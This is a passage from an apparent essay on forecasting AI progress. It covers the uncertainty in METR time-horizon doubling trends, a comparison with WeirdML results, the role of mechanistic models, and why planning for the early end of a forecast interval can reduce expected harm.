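The reworked example gives a rough estimate of how much better measurement would help. With process noise included and only a straight-line trend considered, the interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0 years. Doubling the number of tasks, if their errors are independent, would halve the measurement noise variance and lower the late end to 3.6 years. Perfect measurements would narrow the interval to between 1.0 and 3.2 years, and testing more models from the same two years couldn't narrow it further. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation in progress itself.

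### Is a simple fit good enough?

METR says it did the least work needed for a robust result because building tasks and timing people are so expensive. The original task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is more than 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were recorded at twice their true length relative to the shortest, the doubling time would change by only about 7%. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds also hardly affects the long-run slope.

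*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers some independent support for METR's estimate of the doubling time. On a different set of machine-learning problems, it finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8), compared with METR's 4.3 months for models since 2023. The two differ much more on the time horizon of a given model. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's suite, a gap equal to about eight months of growth at WeirdML's rate.

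But the trends behind the similar averages changed in opposite directions. On WeirdML, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview (September 2024), then every 6.5 months up to Opus 4.6. METR's trend sped up over roughly the same period. The early WeirdML estimates are very uncertain, but a forecaster who used only recent models would get quite different dates from the two suites.

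METR's Tom Cunningham raises the related concern that a consistent error in the guessed lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The simple fit is therefore sound for estimating the long-run slope but weaker for judging a recent change. Its defenders can fairly add that METR's seven-month trend proved too slow because the pace changed, and better error bars on each horizon wouldn't have prevented that forecasting error.

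### Should models of causes replace trends?

Unlike a trend line, a mechanistic model accounts for chips, researchers and AI's own contribution to research, so its forecast can change if investment slows or AI starts to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress there from accelerating further. If that is right, extending the past rate will give dates that are too late.

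The causes are hard to quantify. In the AI Futures Model, one poorly known parameter can move the date by about two decades. Anthropic says it redacted parts of that assessment to avoid helping other AI developers. METR at least published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and other forecasters who rely on private data could do the same.

Mechanistic models are more useful alongside the curves than in place of them. Forecasters can use both to make predictions about the AI models released over the next six months, then weight each method by its log score. However, mechanistic models should have an advantage when the causes of growth change, and a test over a period when those causes stay the same won't show it.

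### Planning for the early end

Decision-makers may not need a precise date. If preparing too late does much more harm than preparing too early, they should plan for a date well before the median. Suppose each month late does ten times as much harm as each month early. Expected harm is then lowest if they plan for the date by which the crossing has a 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%, chance of having happened. In the example with all three curves, that date is 0.8 years after the last model, compared with a median of 1.4 years.

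Waiting for better evidence also uses up time to prepare. If the forecaster in the example waits ten months and two more models fall on the trend line, the straight-line interval with process noise narrows to 1.1–2.9 years. That is narrower than perfect measurement of the first six models could make it, but by then almost half of the time to the central date has passed.

This is a good argument against waiting, but planning for the early end still requires a careful distribution. With measurement noise alone, the 9% date in the example is 1.2 years after the last model. Adding process noise and the other curves moves it almost five months earlier. The best date to plan for also depends on how much harm acting too soon would do. If acting too early and acting too late are equally harmful, the best date is the median.
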